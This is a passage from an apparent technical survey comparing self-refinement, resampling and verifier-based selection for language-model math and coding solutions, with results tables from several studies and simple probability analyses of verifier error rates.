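Having GPT-4o check solutions matched its accuracy at solving the problems itself, with 40% of the tokens (words or parts of words). The 193 tokens reported for each check must exclude what GPT-4o read, because the solutions alone averaged 551 tokens, so the real saving was smaller. Checking three candidate solutions also takes more tokens than having GPT-4o solve the problem once.

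Checking was worthwhile here because Qwen3-4B was already almost as accurate as GPT-4o, but that also left little to gain. The improvement of 1.6 points amounts to about three problems. The cost argument is therefore strongest when the small model has the least room to improve. At the same 40% cost ratio, Llama 2's users could have gained 23 points by having GPT-4 answer two fifths of the GSM8K problems.

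A strong verifier helps most on tasks where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factoring a large number, where multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. A program can often do such checks, though, and then the strong model isn't needed. Grade-school mathematics seems to have been the opposite kind of task for GPT-4, which judged only about 89% of Llama 2's solutions correctly with the prompting Zhang and colleagues used.

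### Trying again without looking back

A second objection is that the small model's gains may not come from critique and revision. The oracle ceiling is the share of problems that at least one of two attempts solves, so a solver that simply started over whenever the answer key marked it wrong would also improve. To show that critique and revision add something, an experiment has to compare them with a fresh attempt, using the same verifier to choose which problems to retry.

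The gain from fresh attempts has a simple form. Let p be the solver's chance of solving a given problem. The chance that one attempt fails and the next succeeds is (1 − p)·p, and the chance that the first succeeds and the next fails is the same. Let v be the average of this quantity over all problems. If the verifier's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f don't depend on p, then:

gain from a fresh attempt = (d − f)·v

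This is positive whenever the verifier flags wrong solutions more often than correct ones. A refiner that breaks most correct solutions needs a verifier that is much better at telling the two apart.

Zhang and colleagues did not report this baseline for one round, but their training data allow an estimate of v, the chance of drawing a wrong solution and then a right one. Llama 2 wrote 56,843 critiques on GSM8K, which equals the number of pairs of a wrong and a right solution among its ten attempts at each problem. Ten solutions make 90 ordered pairs, so v is the number of wrong-then-right pairs for each problem divided by 90, averaged over the problems. With 7,000 to 7,500 training problems, v is between 8.4% and 9.0%. The same calculation for Gemma gives 7.8% to 8.4%.

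| Gain on GSM8K (points) | Llama 2, trained refiner | Llama 2, fresh attempt (estimate) | Gemma, trained refiner | Gemma, fresh attempt (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gold labels | 8.8 | 8.4–9.0 | 11.1 | 7.8–8.4 |
| With GPT-4 as verifier | 4.2 | 6.4–6.9 | 6.2 | 6.2–6.6 |

By this estimate, Llama 2's trained refiner was no better at fixing errors than starting again. Gemma's was about three points better with gold labels, but no better with GPT-4. The refiners did worse with GPT-4 because they broke so many of the correct solutions it wrongly flagged. A model that has solved a problem once can usually solve it again, so a fresh attempt by Llama 2 would have broken only about a quarter of these solutions, whereas its refiner broke about two thirds.

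The estimates are rough because they come from training problems, and the model sampled those solutions with some randomness, whereas its test answers always used the most likely next word. GPT-4's false alarms were probably also more common on hard problems, where a fresh attempt is more likely to fail, so the figures for fresh attempts with GPT-4 may be too high. The estimates are still good enough to show that a gain of nine points with gold labels is weak evidence of self-correction.

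The retrained Llama 2 lost 11.2 points with GPT-3.5 as its verifier. But GPT-3.5's F1 score suggests that it flagged wrong solutions about 20 percentage points more often than correct ones. By the same formula, its verdicts would probably have produced a small gain with fresh attempts in place of the refiner.

### Ten samples and a weak verifier

Zhang and colleagues tested resampling on a larger scale. The small model wrote ten solutions to each problem, and its own trained classifier estimated the probability that each was correct. The system added up these probabilities for each distinct answer and chose the answer with the highest total. A second version also had the refiner rewrite every solution that scored below a threshold and used the rewrites in the vote.

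| Method | Llama 2, GSM8K (%) | Llama 2, easy MATH (%) | Gemma, GSM8K (%) | Gemma, easy MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 37.2 | 23.8 | 36.3 | 27.1 |
| One revision, GPT-4 decides | 41.4 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Ten samples, weak self-verifier | 44.3 | 30.9 | 39.5 | 34.3 |
| Ten samples plus refinement | 46.0 | 29.8 | 41.1 | 35.9 |

Llama 2 did better with ten samples and a classifier than with a revision guided by GPT-4, even though the classifier had been nearly useless for choosing what to revise. Adding refinement brought its GSM8K accuracy to 46.0%, which matched one revision with gold labels but used no test labels. Gemma, however, did better with GPT-4's verdicts on both benchmarks.

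A weak classifier is more useful for weighting a vote among solutions than for picking the top-scoring one, because its errors on separate solutions partly cancel and correct solutions agree more often than wrong ones do. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighted vote beat both a plain majority vote and picking the top-scoring solution, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how much the classifier contributed.

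Drawing ten samples per question took 4.5 times as long as drawing one, while a single revision guided by the self-verifier took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. The version with refinement took even more computation, so its extra 1.7 points for Llama 2 on GSM8K don't show that refining beats drawing more samples.

Huang and colleagues had already asked for comparisons at equal compute, and showed how much they can matter. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues ran debate with three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test set and compared it with a majority vote over as many independent answers as the debate generated (*self-consistency*). A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, the scores were 83.0% and 88.2%. Debate had looked good in earlier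 work partly because it was compared with a vote over only three answers.

### Repairing programs or writing new ones

Programming allows a cleaner experiment, because unit tests can decide which programs need another attempt. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) gave models Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark and the harder APPS. When a program failed, the model received the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repaired version. The researchers compared this with independently sampling the same total number of programs. They used the full set of tests that defined a correct program, so both methods had an oracle verifier.

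The results depended on how the budget was split between initial programs and repairs. On APPS, GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once, for up to 20 programs in total. Its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent attempts. When it wrote only 2 programs and repaired each failure 10 times, the ratio was 0.97, so repair did slightly worse than independent attempts. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs.

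Olausson and colleagues concluded that varied first attempts matter more than repeated repairs, because a varied set is more likely to include an attempt close to a working program. They also found it hard to predict where repair would help. Programs for easier problems are easier to repair, but a new attempt at those problems is also more likely to succeed.

Better explanations made a larger difference. When GPT-4 explained the faults in GPT-3.5's programs, or either model explained those in programs by Code Llama (Meta's programming model), repair beat independent sampling from the weaker model at every budget. Human explanations raised the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed from 33.3% to 52.6%. These results are the best evidence here for using a strong model as a critic, although the first objection still applies because the baseline was more samples from the weak model rather than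 a program written by the strong one.

Newer models seem to make better use of error messages. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout solved 89.6% of the problems with repair and 86.0% with resampling. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% and 90.9%, a difference of four problems. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% with either method. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with resampling. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. However, only repair attempts included the error message, which gave them an advantage, and the two methods used different amounts of randomness. The comparison can still help someone choose between them, but it doesn't show what a bare verdict of "wrong" would achieve.

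### Refining every sample

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, argue for revision even without a verifier. Their method draws eight solutions and puts each through four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote then picks the final answer. They argue against drawing more samples because new ones mostly repeat old ideas. On AIME 2024, they grouped solutions by meaning and found about 1.2 groups among two samples and only 2.5 among 32.

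The table shows accuracy on MATH500. In the reward model column, a separate model scored the eight original solutions and chose the best.

| Model | One answer (%) | Vote over eight (%) | Reward model picks from eight (%) | Eight refined, then vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 58.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.8 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
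| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 56.2 |

Refinement came first in every row, but it used much more computation. One initial solution and four rounds of three steps make 13 model calls per sample, or 104 in total, compared with 8 for the plain vote. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they held the number of samples fixed, not the total computation. They report the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, but they didn't run a majority vote with the same computation budget.

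Such a baseline could be strong. In the work on combining verifiers described below, a majority vote over repeated samples from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.0% on MATH500, well above the 56.2% for refinement in Bilal and colleagues' test. The prompts and possibly the model versions differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that the initial solutions in that test were unusually poor.

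The large gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B may have a similar explanation. It still reached 55.6% without the critique step, so nearly all the improvement came from continuing and rewriting. Some of the first solutions may have been unfinished or badly formatted, which another pass could easily fix. More rounds did not reliably help either. On problems from the AMC, a high-school math competition, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% with two rounds and 42.5% with four.

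### Sampling until the verifier accepts

Independent sampling has its own ceiling when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose a system keeps drawing solutions until the verifier accepts one. The chance that the accepted solution is correct is:

p·(1 − f) / (p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·(1 − d))

With GPT-4's error rates on Llama 2's GSM8K solutions (d = 92%, f = 15%), an accepted solution has a 91% chance of being correct if the solver gets the problem right half the time, but a 36% chance if the solver gets it right one time in twenty. The system will eventually accept a solution to the harder problem, but usually a wrong one, and a bigger budget doesn't change that probability.

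In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in programming. Their verifier was the ordinary tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and they used much more thorough tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each model.

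Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. So if a weak model's accuracy among programs that pass the verifier is lower than a strong model's accuracy on one attempt, the weak model can't catch up by resampling, however many samples it draws. Several of the models tested could not match one attempt by GPT-4o.

They also counted the harm from bugs by giving one point for a correct program, subtracting a set number of points for a faulty program that passed the tests, and giving zero if no program passed. Even if samples cost nothing to produce, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and programs that pass the tests on hard problems are more likely to be faulty. When a faulty program lost more points than a correct one earned, the best number of attempts for some weak models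 was zero.

As with filtering training data, a missed error does more harm here than a false alarm, because it ends the search with a wrong answer, while a false alarm only leads to another attempt.

Zhou and colleagues found that a strong verifier can still bring a weak solver close to a stronger one. They drew 64 solutions per problem, had GPT-4o discard those it judged wrong, and measured the accuracy of a random solution from the rest. On the same 181 problems from their cost study, filtering reduced the accuracy gap between the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 from 10.3 points to 2.5. The smaller model gained more because GPT-4o caught more of its mistakes. These problems were in a favourable range of difficulty. Across whole subject areas, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver.

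A better verifier doesn't always help. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier, they lost little on very easy problems, very hard ones, or solutions from strong models. But neither verifier added much in these cases, about 10 points at most.

Their work also suggests that choosing the models is a good use for a limited supply of gold labels. They labeled solutions to half of the problems, measured each verifier's balanced accuracy on those solutions, and used the results to pick a solver for the other half. With Qwen3-32B as verifier, this method selected the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for easy problems, the 9-billion one for medium problems and the 27-billion one for hard problems. On the easier problems, the smaller models came close to the largest one's accuracy with much less computation.

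### Combining weak verifiers

Several weak verifiers might replace a strong one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, which combines the scores of up to 33 open reward models and language-model judges. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 solutions to each problem, and Weaver selects one.

A simple average of the scores works poorly because some verifiers are much worse than others. Weaver gives each verifier a weight based on its estimated accuracy, and it estimates that accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose two verifiers make independent mistakes, with false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂ and detection rates d₁ and d₂. If a share a of the solutions is correct, both verifiers accept a solution with probability:

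a·(1 − f₁)·(1 − f₂) + (1 − a)·(1 − d₁)·(1 − d₂)

Measuring the left-hand side, the rate at which both verifiers accept, requires no labels. Every pair of verifiers gives another such equation, and together these equations approximately determine the error rates. Weaver needs labels for only 1% of the problems, mainly to estimate a. Real verifiers tend to make mistakes on the same hard problems, which violates the independence assumption and may explain why each added verifier helped less than the one before.

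| Method | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Average of four benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, first solution | 78.0 | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote over 100 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| Simple average of ten top reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| Oracle picks from 100 | 98.6 | 81.0 | 91.9 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, one attempt | 94.4 | 74.0 | 86.7 |

Weaver captured 82% of the gain available from an oracle, while the majority vote captured 16%. The oracle figures for GPQA and the two other multiple-choice benchmarks are partly due to luck, because a model that tries 100 times may guess the right option. The gain is also large on MATH500, where guessing hardly helps.

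Weaver used 3,300 verifier judgements per problem to beat a single attempt by o3-mini by one point on average, so the objection about computation also applies here. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced the computation by training a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. On GPQA, the smaller model kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and cut the computation per question from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). They trained it on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so it might not work as well on new kinds of problem.

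### Asking the strong verifier only when it matters

A system can also save money by using the strong verifier on only some solutions. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) gives a rule for choosing them. A cheap verifier gives each solution a score w, its estimated probability of being correct. The system accepts the solution if w is above an upper threshold, rejects it if w is below a lower one, and sends it to the strong verifier if w is in between.

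The thresholds depend on how much harm each mistake does relative to a strong check. Suppose accepting a wrong solution is as bad as using 20 strong checks, and rejecting a correct one is as bad as using 5. If a solution has probability w of being correct, the expected loss is 20·(1 − w) for accepting it without a check, 5·w for rejecting it and 1 for asking the strong model. The best choice is therefore to accept above 0.95, reject below 0.2 and ask in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a rule with two thresholds is optimal when the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that solutions scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The scores also have to separate correct solutions from wrong ones, because a verifier that gave every solution the average success rate would be calibrated but wouldn't help decide which solutions to check.

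The algorithm doesn't assume calibration. It starts with two thresholds and adjusts them as the strong verifier returns verdicts, aiming to keep both kinds of error within chosen limits. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier, because without those checks it couldn't detect that it was accepting wrong solutions.

In one test, GPT-4o mini filled in small Sudoku grids one digit at a time, and a DeepSeek model served as the cheap verifier.

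| When the system asked the strong verifier | Puzzles solved (%) | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 44.2 | 5.32 |
| When unsure, 1% target for each error | 43.1 | 2.87 |
| When unsure, 5% target | 42.1 | 2.06 |
| When unsure, 20% target | 36.2 | 0.76 |
| Never | 33.6 | 0 |

With the 1% target, the system lost about one point and made 46% fewer strong checks. On the hardest level of MATH, the low-compute scores were less decisive and the system avoided a smaller share of strong checks. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when it always used the strong check.

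The "strong verifier" in these tests had access to the answers. For Sudoku, a program compared each digit with the known solution, and for MATH, GPT-4o compared the final answer with the answer key. The results therefore show how to ration gold labels or careful human checks. A strong model without the answers would make some mistakes when checking solutions.

The same reasoning applies to choosing which solutions to send to a strong verifier before one round of refinement. Llama 2's trained refiner fixes 14% of wrong solutions and breaks 68% of correct ones. At those rates, a perfect verdict helps most when the weaker verifier's score is about 0.17, adding an average of 0.12 correct answers per solution checked. The gain falls to 0.07 at a score of 0.5 and 0.014 at 0.9. With a refiner like this one, the strong verifier should mostly check solutions that the weaker verifier scores as probably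 wrong.
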